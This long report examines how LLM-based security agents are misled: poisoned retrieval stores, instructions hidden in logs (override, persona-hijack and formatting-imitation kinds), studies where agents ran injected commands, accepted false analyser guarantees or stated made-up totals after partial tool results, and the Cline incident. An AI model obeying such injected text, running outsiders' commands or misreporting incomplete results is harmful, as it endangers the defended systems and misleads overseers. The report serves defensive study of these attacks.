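Letting the agent read only established sources is the safest option, but the agent then loses the recent information that retrieval was meant to supply. Public information about new vulnerabilities can be very poor even when nobody is trying to mislead an agent. The React2Shell vulnerability became public on 3 December 2025, and according to VulnCheck, a company that catalogues exploits, the first wave of published exploit code was almost entirely useless and AI-generated. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck's reviewers had approved 128 exploits and blocked 127. The security company Trend Micro found nearly 145 public exploits of varying quality and warned that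 misconceptions about the flaw could lead to ineffective defences. An agent that searched for React2Shell in that first week would have found many sources that were wrong.

### Relabelled records in an intrusion detector

A knowledge base can also hold past network traffic instead of written advice. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose knowledge base holds 2,000 labelled examples, 200 for each of ten kinds of traffic. For each new network connection, the detector retrieves the five most similar examples, and a small language model, Mistral-7B, then names the kind of traffic. To poison the knowledge base, the researchers copied records of attacks and labelled the copies harmless. Each copy keeps the original record's vector, so it still ranks highly when a similar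 attack arrives.

Their main defence exploits this mismatch. It calculates the average vector, or centre, of each kind of traffic and measures how far a record lies from each centre. If the nearest centre does not match the record's label, the record gets a penalty:

s = (d_label − d_min) / (d_label + ε)

Here d_label is the distance from the record to the centre for its stated label, d_min is the distance to the nearest centre, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a record labelled harmless lies 0.8 from the harmless centre and 0.3 from the nearest centre, which belongs to an attack type. Its penalty is (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.8, or about 0.63. The system subtracts 0.3 times the penalty from the record's retrieval score, so the record drops in the ranking but stays in the knowledge base.

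The researchers measured the effect with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the ten kinds of traffic. The detector scored 0.270 without poisoning or defence. The researchers define "recovery" as the defended system's score divided by this clean score. The last column below shows the undefended system's score divided by the same clean score.

| False records added | Macro-F1, undefended | Macro-F1, defended | Recovery | Same ratio, undefended |
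|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

At 30% poisoning, the detector kept 0.57 of its clean score with the defence and 0.62 without it. The defence helped slightly at 1%, made almost no difference at 5% and did harm from 10% upwards. Apurba and colleagues think that moving suspicious records down the list also displaced useful genuine ones. The test also favoured the defence, because the researchers calculated the centres before adding any false records. An attacker who could write to the whole store might shift the centres or place false records close to the harmless one, but the study did not test either attack.

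The detector was also weak to begin with, scoring 0.270 on the same 499 connections where XGBoost, an ordinary classifier, scored 0.678. The researchers therefore present their work as a study of defences and recommend running such a detector behind a conventional one.

Poor retrieval is probably part of the reason. In a separate test on 200 connections, the five retrieved records included at least one of the correct kind only 19% of the time, compared with about 41% (1 − 0.9^5) for five records picked at random from this knowledge base. Poisoning results from a detector that usually retrieves the wrong examples are weak evidence of how much poisoning would harm one that works well.

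### Who can write to threat feeds and case stores

Security teams share threat intelligence, which includes reports on attackers and lists of indicators, such as web domains or file fingerprints linked to attacks. Many feeds collect this information from blogs, code repositories and social media, where anyone can publish. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker can therefore publish false documents where the system collects them, without breaking into the knowledge base. Apurba and colleagues add that false documents can also enter through case stores shared between security teams and through automated programs that attach outside information to alerts. Fewer people and systems can write to an organisation's own store, but Solanki and colleagues list dishonest operators and compromised upstream systems as ways in.

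In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who prepares a web domain for a future attack and publishes a blog post calling it harmless before anyone else has written about it. That post alone led the model to report that the domain was benign. The researchers then gave each source a credibility score based on PageRank, Google's early method of ranking web pages by the links they receive. Threat reports rarely cite one another, so the system counted a citation whenever a language model judged that a later document built on an earlier one. With these scores, the model answered that it did not know whether the domain was dangerous.

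In five further tests, Jia and colleagues added ten false passages about a known group of attackers. The system answered four correctly and gave no answer to the fifth, for which it had retrieved only false passages. The knowledge base held only about 300 excerpts, so these tests are demonstrations and can't be used to estimate an error rate. The scores also penalise accurate reports of new threats, because the first report of a threat has no later documents to support it. The researchers did not measure how often their method would suppress such a report.

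Sharing case records can make a false claim look better supported than it is. Suppose an agent at one company reads the false blog post, closes an alert about the domain and records the case in a store shared with partner companies. A partner's agent now finds both the post and a closed case from a company it trusts. If a public feed collects from that store, the feed becomes a third source. A check that counts sources would fail because all three depend on the same blog post.

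The credibility score could add to the problem, because it rises with each later document that builds on the post. Jia and colleagues warn that false intelligence can spread between organisations, but they did not measure how often this happens.

Attackers have planted false evidence for human analysts before. *ARBITRA* (2026) cites the 2018 Olympic Destroyer malware, which is attributed to the Sandworm group but was built to look like the work of another group, Lazarus. If an analyst's report blamed Lazarus, every knowledge base that stored the report would contain the false attribution.

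### How many false documents an attacker needs

Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that in a well-run knowledge base, provenance signing (a cryptographic record of who wrote each document) and human curation would normally prevent an attacker from supplying close to 30% of the records. When they added only one or two false records, the detector's scores did not change.

A false document's chance of being retrieved depends on how many genuine documents compete with it for the k places, not on the share of false documents in the whole store. In the intrusion detector, each false record competed with 200 genuine records of the same kind of attack. If all 201 were equally likely to rank highly, the false one would appear among the five retrieved about 2.5% of the time, usually alongside four genuine ones. The blog post about the new domain had no such competition. It scored 0.84 for similarity,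 while the legitimate document that ranked first once the credibility scores were in use scored 0.68.

This explains why single documents failed in one study and succeeded in several others. *Poisoned Playbooks* used one write-up per target, and for most commands Solanki and colleagues needed only one rule to reach the model. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one false text per question and still changed the answers on several general-knowledge datasets. An attacker can also choose a subject with little genuine coverage, such as any new attack.

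Early experiments also overstated the danger because they used simpler retrieval than many real systems. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on a system that splits documents into short passages and uses a second model, a reranker, to rescore them. The attack's success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) also found large drops for existing attacks and argues that future tests should include a reranker. But when Nie and colleagues designed false documents for the fuller system, the attack succeeded more than 88% of the time in their main test. Rerankers favour passages that answer the question directly, which false passages can do as well as true ones.

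Curation depends on reviewers recognising false documents. They can test exploit code by running it, but confirming that a new domain is harmless is much harder. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten professional threat hunters were as likely to believe fake threat reports as real ones. The sample was small, but the result gives little reason to rely on reviewers who only read the documents.

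Provenance checks work best for knowledge bases that few people should be able to edit. Solanki and colleagues judged their tests by comparing each retrieved rule with a verified copy of the 60 genuine rules, and that comparison would be enough to catch any rule an attacker had added. Public threat intelligence has no such verified copy, and a signature on a blog post proves only who wrote it, not whether its content is true.

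Stores that agents write to are harder to protect. *MemoryDojo* (2026) studies agents that save information after each session and retrieve it in later ones. False content that an agent reads once can enter its memory this way, even if the attacker never accesses the memory system. The saved entry has valid provenance because the organisation's own agent wrote it. Microsoft's triage agent partly avoids this by storing a lesson only when an analyst chooses to, which works as long as the analyst notices when a lesson is wrong.

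## Instructions hidden in logs and other evidence

A prompt injection is text that instructs a model to do something, such as call an alert harmless, whereas a forged document misleads it with false facts. In most settings, the attacker has to get this text in front of the model, for example by placing it on a web page that an AI assistant will visit. In security work, defenders do this for the attacker when they log what attackers send and have a model read the log. They can't simply stop logging this text, because it is often the best evidence of the attack.

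### From a web request to a verdict

Suppose an attacker is probing a company's public website:

1. The attacker sends a request containing database commands, hoping that the site will run them. The request also has a "user agent" field, where a browser normally gives its name and version. The sender can write anything there, and this attacker writes an instruction for any AI system that reads it later.
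2. The web server copies the field into its log, because unusual user agents help investigators recognise scanning tools.
3. The SIEM collects the log, and a detection rule raises an alert about the database commands.
4. The triage system adds the log entry to the model's prompt, next to the developers' own instructions.
5. The model reads all of this as one sequence of text and returns a verdict. If it treats the attacker's text as an instruction, it may dismiss the alert.

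The attacker needs no password and never accesses the SIEM or the model directly. The database commands in the first step exploit a similar weakness: a program runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separate input, so it has to infer which parts of its prompt are instructions and which are evidence.

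Attackers also control the text of the usernames they try at a login page, the web domains their programs look up and the emails they send. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an AI agent to forward a user's private messages. The user only has to ask for a summary of the inbox for the agent to read that text. An agent that checks suspicious emails has to read such messages, and one that analyzes malware will read the comments and messages that the malware's author put in the code.

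### Four kinds of hidden instruction

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often hidden instructions in logs change a model's output. They generated logs of common attacks and added an instruction to a field that an outsider could write. The instructions were of four kinds:

- Direct overrides tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- Persona hijacks claim to come from someone in authority, such as a security administrator.
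- Context manipulation imitates the system's own formatting, so that the log appears to end and a finished verdict appears to follow.
- Obfuscated payloads make the instruction look like encoded data.

The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers tested each task with four levels of defence. The naive setup pasted the log into the prompt without protection. The structured setup put each field inside labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two setups kept these tags, but the sanitised setup also replaced suspicious phrases with a placeholder, while the constrained setup instead forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels.

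Each of the 48 combinations used 200 logs, 120 of which recorded attacks and contained a hidden instruction. An instruction succeeded if the model called the attack harmless, left it out of the summary or advised against acting on it. The table shows the success rate of the most effective kind of instruction for each task, followed by the average over all kinds and tasks.

| Setup | Classification | Summary | Recommended response | Average, all kinds and tasks |
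|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Structured | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Sanitised | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Constrained | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the danger. Obfuscated payloads never worked and direct overrides rarely did, so an attacker would use one of the other two kinds. The constrained setup has the lowest average, but against the most effective instructions it did no better overall than the sanitised setup. (The main rates have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points.)

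Constraining the output seems to have made classification worse. Persona hijacks succeeded on 33% of attack logs in the constrained setup, compared with 15% in the structured one. The constraint takes effect only after the model has read the false claim of authority, and it may turn a doubtful answer into a plain "benign".

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt because the model decides what to leave out. In the naive setup, context manipulation succeeded 96% of the time without producing a single explicit verdict of "benign", according to the researchers' count. The summaries usually omitted the attack or played it down, so a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed them. (The count may be too low, because the one such summary that the paper prints does call the log benign.)

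The study used one small model and artificial logs, and it does not report how the defences affected verdicts on the 80 harmless logs. It also shows how quickly results of this kind go out of date. A simulated analyst that the researchers built from earlier findings predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time in the naive setup, but they never caused GPT-4o-mini to classify an attack as harmless.

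### Logs that suggest a command

Hidden instructions can also lead an agent to run a command. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this on agents that debug cloud software and read many of the same logs as security agents. Error messages often repeat the input that caused the error, so an ordinary website user can write text into the site's logs.

The benchmark has 42 cases, of which 32 contain an injected command and 10 are harmless. Eight models each worked through every case five times, and the test system intercepted commands before they could run. The table gives the results when the agent's instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems.

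| Model | Issued the injected command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command in harmless cases | Detected the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
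| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

The 86.2% figure comes from an older open model that, even without an attacker, issued dangerous commands in 44% of harmless trials. Many of the successful injections looked like routine repair advice. GPT-4o never followed a crude injection in five trials, but it followed one citing an invented company procedure all five times.

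Detecting an injection did not always prevent a model from attempting dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the injected command, but in 31 of 160 trials it issued a different dangerous one. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a command as suspicious, removed the malicious web address and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a live system's settings.

Shah found that telling the agents to report their findings without fixing anything helped most models. With that instruction, Llama still issued the injected command in 30.0% of trials, but no other model did so in more than 1.9%.

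Filters that scan text for injections missed almost all of them. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 injections, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source classifier caught 1 and wrongly flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool results. Yet the filters detected the same injections when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format. The timestamps and error codes apparently made the text look like normal operational data.

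### Injection rates in autumn 2026

Newer models resist injection better, although the published tests do not use security logs. OpenAI separates direct attacks, which a user types into the chat, from indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. An instruction hidden in a log entry would be indirect. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, failing on 2.87% of the indirect attacks. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% in August, though the two tests may not be identical.

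Anthropic reports results on a benchmark of 1,804 indirect attacks, which the testing company Gray Swan developed with model developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the US. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 4.8% of the time against the slightly older Claude Opus 5. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This figure is probably also for 15 attempts, because ctsd gives the same 4.8% for Opus 5.

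Models have improved since those in *LogJack*, most clearly in tests where the agent operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that attackers with 200 attempts broke through Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases when it had no extra safeguards, a rate that matches 11 of 14 scenarios. In a September test of Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios. But progress has not been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections.

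Low rates can also rise when the attacks improve. At launch, Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, its score had risen to 4.8%, after Anthropic added 670 newer attacks and nine scenarios to the results.

Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker that learns from its failures. A strong version succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, and at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios. Probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions cut the success rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this a stress test because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each.

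In this stress test, all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a classifier flags a request for risky cybersecurity content, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5.1. This happened with about 64% of requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and no attack succeeded in any of them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the classifier may have sent the more dangerous requests to Opus 4.8.

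Alerts and malware contain the kind of material such a classifier is meant to detect, so a security team could choose the newer model and still get some of its verdicts from the older one. Anthropic did not test alert triage, so these figures don't show how often that would happen. The older model was no easier to fool on the fixed set of Gray Swan attacks.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the system. Sending another web request takes almost no effort, but each failed injection may leave an alert for an analyst to investigate, and the attacker usually can't see the verdict. For triage, the success rate of a single attempt is therefore often more informative than the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. An attacker who practises beforehand on the same commercial model could still find an instruction that works on the first real attempt.

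### Deleting suspicious text can delete the evidence

Defenders can filter out anything that looks like an instruction before the model reads the log, but in the website example this could remove the best evidence in the record. Browsers don't put instructions to AI systems in their user agent field, so the hidden instruction is a strong sign of an attack. If the filter replaces it with a placeholder, the model may receive only what looks like an ordinary request with a missing field.

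The filter can also remove genuine traces of an attack. Pandey and Bhujang added each instruction to a field that could already contain part of the attack, such as the requested web address, so a filter that removes too much would delete the attack's database commands along with the instruction. An attacker who knew roughly what the filter removes could word an attack so that the filter hides it.

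Pandey and Bhujang did not measure how much evidence their filter destroyed, but one result fits this explanation. Direct overrides corrupted 5% of summaries in the structured setup and 15% after the filter removed suspicious phrases. The filter may have removed a warning sign that the model would otherwise have noticed, but the study did not test this.

Altering the text also makes later searches less reliable. If the same odd username appears on five servers, an agent can link the attempts by searching for it, but not if the username has been replaced with a placeholder. A safer design keeps the original log unchanged in the SIEM and treats a filter match as a reason to escalate. This works only when the filter detects the injection, which the filters in *LogJack* almost never did.

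### Defences that leave the log intact

Tagging log fields as data takes little effort and preserves the evidence. In the Watchtower tests, it reduced the success rate of the most effective attack on classification from 68% to 17%, but that of the most effective attack on summaries only from 96% to 75%. Tags work only if the model treats the text inside them as data, and context manipulation works by imitating the tags. Developers can make imitation harder by escaping special characters, so that text inside a log field can't close the tag around it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend doing this by default.

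Restricting the output to fixed fields stops the model from copying an attacker's text into a report or passing it to another agent. The verdict can still be wrong, because "benign" is an allowed answer. The restriction is more useful if the model must also give evidence. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the specific log fields that support a benign verdict.

An ordinary program could then check who was able to write those fields. If the model dismissed the website alert because of its user agent, the program would reject the dismissal, since the attacker wrote that field. If the model cited the web server's record that it had blocked the request, the program could accept the dismissal. Text written by outsiders could still justify an escalation, but never a dismissal on its own. The check would not stop every attack, because a hidden instruction might influence which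 trustworthy field the model cites and how the model interprets that field.

A third defence separates the model that reads logs from the one that acts. The reading model has no tools and passes on only fixed fields, such as an address, a time and a count of failed logins, to the acting model, which never receives the raw log. This would block most of the injected commands in *LogJack* if no field allows free text.

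Such designs can work well in tests. In CaMeL, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, while another reads untrusted data and cannot call tools. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against a multi-agent version. In a separate benchmark, that version's task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of a system with safeguards on each individual agent.

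Separating the model that reads evidence from the model that acts protects actions better than verdicts. GPT-4o-mini had no tools in the Watchtower tests, but hidden instructions still caused it to label attacks harmless. If the reading model reports that an alert is harmless, nothing triggers the acting model to respond, and the attack continues. A triage system therefore also needs the check on cited evidence, or a rule that sends certain alerts to an analyst regardless of the model's verdict.

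## How models treat wrong reports from security tools

A security tool can mislead a model even when no attacker is involved. Many teams have a model judge the results of static analysers, which inspect source code for flaws without running it. Analysers sometimes report flaws or guarantee protections that don't exist. Models usually check the reported flaws against the code, but they often accept the guarantees.

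### A length check that does not exist

Suppose a program copies a name from an incoming message into a space that holds 64 bytes:

```
6   char name[64];
7   if (packet == NULL)
8       return -1;
9   unsigned len = packet->length;
10  memcpy(name, packet->data, len);
```

The sender chooses the name's length and nothing limits it, so a name that is too long would overwrite neighbouring memory. But the analyser reports that line 8 limits the length to 64. Perhaps it ran on an older version of the file, in which line 8 had that check.

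A model can refute this report by reading line 8, which returns an error only when there is no message. If the model accepts the report, it has no reason to look at the copy again and may call the function safe.

Suppose a developer adds a proper length check before line 10, and the analyser wrongly reports that the check is missing. To verify this alarm, the model has to read the lines before the copy, where it finds the check.

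### What 16,572 audits found

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured this difference using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They wrote an analyser that produced notes on risky operations, then falsified some of the notes. Eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI carried out 16,572 audits, each of which had to end in a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

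The main experiment used 187 of the pairs and six conditions:

| Condition | What the model received with the code |
|---|---|
| No notes | Nothing |
| All true notes | Everything the analyser reported |
| True, relevant notes | Notes about the operations that the repair affected |
| True, irrelevant notes | Notes about other operations |
| False guarantee | For a vulnerable function, a claim that the missing check exists |
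| False alarm | For a repaired function, a claim that the added check is missing |

True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the two configurations that received all of them, and the real effect could be zero.

To measure the harm from false notes, Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations. The first four configurations gave these results:

| Model | Vulnerable functions detected, true notes → false guarantee | Repaired functions cleared, true notes → false alarm |
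|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False guarantees also reduced detection significantly, by 13 to 19 points, in four of the seven models tested later. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations and improved it in two.

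The models' answers suggest why. DeepSeek Chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false guarantees. When prompted separately to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of those in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false guarantees. It could therefore recognise most false guarantees, but often didn't check them during an audit.

### Replicating the asymmetry

Accuracy can hide this effect, because a model that calls nearly every function vulnerable has little room to react to a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

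A = [P(safe | false guarantee) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. If verdicts followed both kinds of false note equally, A would be zero.

Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing the first four configurations, so they fixed the analysis before repeating it on seven new models. The mean asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. On average, false guarantees made "safe" verdicts 11 percentage points more common, while false alarms made "vulnerable" verdicts 6 percentage points less common. The asymmetry was positive in every model except Kimi K2.6, which called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes contained.

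Detection may have dropped partly because the model lost a useful hint, and not only because it trusted the analyser. The true notes included a warning about the missing check, which the false guarantee replaced. When Liu and Gao removed every guarantee from the notes, DeepSeek Chat's detection did not recover, which suggests that the lost warning mattered.

The practical harm also depends on how often real analysers give false guarantees, which the study did not measure. If analysers gave false guarantees for 5% of vulnerable functions, a 19-point drop in detection on those functions would lower overall detection by about one point (0.05 × 19).

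The models audited each function in isolation, and most functions had at most 150 lines. In real software, a check missing from one function may be in another file, and an agent that can open that file might do better. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes so that a model could refute them by reading the function, but a production tool's mistakes may be harder to spot. They tested no models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and nine of the eleven configurations ran without extended reasoning.

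### Checking the tool's claims separately

Changing the instructions did not reliably solve the problem. The most promising change relabelled each guarantee as a claim "to verify". It raised DeepSeek Chat's detection rate under false guarantees from 64% to 82% on the original functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, which could be chance. Liu and Gao had chosen the best of four strategies using the same functions on which they measured its benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Printing the source line that each note cited did not help either, even when that line contradicted the note.

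A separate check worked better:

1. One model call receives the code and the analyser's claims. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides it.
2. A second call audits the function. It receives the confirmed and unclear claims, along with a list of those that the code contradicts.

In the length-check example, the first call would quote line 8 and mark the guarantee as refuted. The second call's input would then show that the analyser was wrong about the copy.

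Liu and Gao finalized this method and their hypothesis before testing on 300 unseen pairs. DeepSeek Chat's detection rate under false guarantees rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy did not fall when the notes were true. Qwen Plus improved from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. The method also doubles the number of model calls.

Prompts that asked models to verify results reduced errors in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models with altered results from several tools. Without such prompts, the models repeated plausible false answers from web searches 68.0% of the time and wrong numbers from a code-running tool 35.5% of the time. Even on calculations they could do correctly without the tool, they adopted its wrong number in 33.5% of cases. These tasks differ from code auditing, so a security team would need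 to test such a prompt on its own cases, including some it did not use to write the prompt.

A check also has to cover the point in doubt. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had to assess records that placed someone in impossible locations. It called a verification tool that compared only the times, then accepted the tool's approval.

Repeating the original call may not help either. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) found that models still adopted wrong answers after checking them if the tool kept returning bad results. Running the analyser again on the same outdated file would repeat the false guarantee.

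### Malformed queries

Sometimes the tool works correctly but the model sends it a faulty query. *StepFly* (2025), a study of automated incident diagnosis, found that a primary source of error was log queries that models write from scratch. The models made syntax mistakes, ignored the templates they had received and left out conditions. A syntax mistake usually produces an error message, but a query with a missing condition can return plausible records from the wrong computers.

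Models also invent the names of fields and parameters. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) attributes invented parameter names mainly to the models, not to poor documentation or unclear requests. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) reports 427 syntax errors in security log queries over five runs of one configuration. The researchers wrote a prompt that allowed only tables and columns from a supplied list, to prevent invented fields.

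Newer models can be much more persistent with queries. In Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues' *CTI-REALM* (2026), agents wrote rules for detecting attacks and could test their queries on real logs. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at least two successful queries in 92% of tasks, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1. An agent that stopped after one good query also fell short of two, so these figures don't measure how often queries failed.

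### Partial results that look complete

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced faults into tools for tasks such as booking travel and managing files, to measure how much an error message helps agents notice a failure. Agents recognised a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an added fault, so some of the apparent detections may have been chance. Telling the agents to check each result did not improve detection.

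A partial result can be especially misleading, as when the office agents mistook five calendar events for the complete list. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, found that an agent using biology tools generally reported when access was refused or a service was unavailable, but often did not mention that results might have been cut off. In a security investigation, a response team given an incomplete list of the computers that contacted a malicious address would isolate those on the list and leave the others connected.

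*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on general office and data tasks in 2,100 runs with faulty tools. When a tool returned partial data, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. In one run, the agent received half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750. When a tool denied access, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15.3% of runs, and reported the failure or gave no result in 78.1%.

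Truncation caused far fewer errors in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, where only 3.5% of responses to truncated results were dishonest. This is probably because those results ended before the value the user had asked for, which made the gap obvious. But in the revenue example, the remaining rows still added up to a believable total.

This difference also affects which remedies work. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before answering cut dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% across all faults. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent values, which reduced invented answers overall but not those based on partial data. Monitoring the agent with a second model and checking its figures with code lowered the rate for partial data from 38.3% to only 32.1%. The code couldn't detect that a total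 was wrong if it matched the rows the agent had received.

The tool should therefore report how many records matched and how many it returned. It should also distinguish a rejected query from an empty search, as the logs of Tsegai and colleagues do. Even with this information, the model needs the option to give no answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents often gave a number even after a warning that the result had failed a check. Allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

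### Invented findings

Models also report flaws that no tool has suggested. In Liu and Gao's tests without notes, DeepSeek Flash with reasoning judged only 36% of the repaired functions safe. Some of the others may have contained a different flaw, but the model clearly called code vulnerable too often.

Models show the same tendency when they read logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 scenarios and found that they often reported harmless activity as an attack. Unusual names and large amounts of activity seemed to trigger these false alarms. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested did the opposite and dismissed too many alerts. The difference may be because Anand and colleagues gave their models the relevant logs directly, so the models never had to interpret a search that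 returned nothing.

Invented findings waste software maintainers' time. In *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe reports with fabricated vulnerability identifiers, functions that do not exist and attack paths that could not work. They warn that a model can also turn an analyser's doubtful alert into a polished report that looks like careful research.

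The main example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By mid-2025, its maintainers considered about 20% of the reports submitted to its bug bounty programme to be low-quality AI output, and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. In January 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the programme. These figures are not an error rate for models, because people chose what to submit and roughly three-quarters of the reports were neither valid nor labelled as AI output.

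## Agents that can act

An invented finding wastes a reader's time, but a wrong verdict does direct damage once the agent can act on it. Response tools can isolate a computer (disconnect it from the network), block an address, disable a user's account or change a detection rule. In the accounting-server case, a mistake could take the server offline as follows:

1. The agent finds the command from two in the morning, retrieves no note about the nightly backup and returns "malicious" with 90% confidence.
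2. A rule compares the confidence with a threshold and turns the verdict into a request to isolate the server.
3. The response tool checks the request's format and confirms that the agent's account may isolate computers.
4. The tool isolates the server and reports success. The backup stops halfway, and in the morning the staff can't open the accounts.

No step after the first checks whether the verdict was right, and the success message means only that the server is offline.

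### Acting for someone without permission

Agents usually act through a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. A security agent's account tends to have wide permissions, because an alert can concern any computer in the organisation. Most people whose text the agent reads lack those permissions. If one of them gets the agent to use its permissions on their behalf, the agent is a "confused deputy". *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun) lists this among attackers' goals. Someone can also cause it by accident. For example, a contractor who isn't allowed to read the payroll server's logs could ask the agent to summarise them, and the agent would read them with its own account.

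In December 2025, Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, set up an agent to sort the issues, or problem reports, that users file on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, could run shell commands while reading it. An instruction hidden in an issue's title could therefore make the agent a confused deputy that ran an outsider's commands.

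The agent's listed permissions allowed it to read Cline's code and write to issues, but not to change the code. However, it shared a cache of temporary files with the automated process that built nightly releases, and that process held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Anyone who controlled the agent could use the cache to reach those credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one active. It had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program,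 which stayed available for about eight hours. The token was probably taken through the agent, but this is not proven because Cline does not say who took it.

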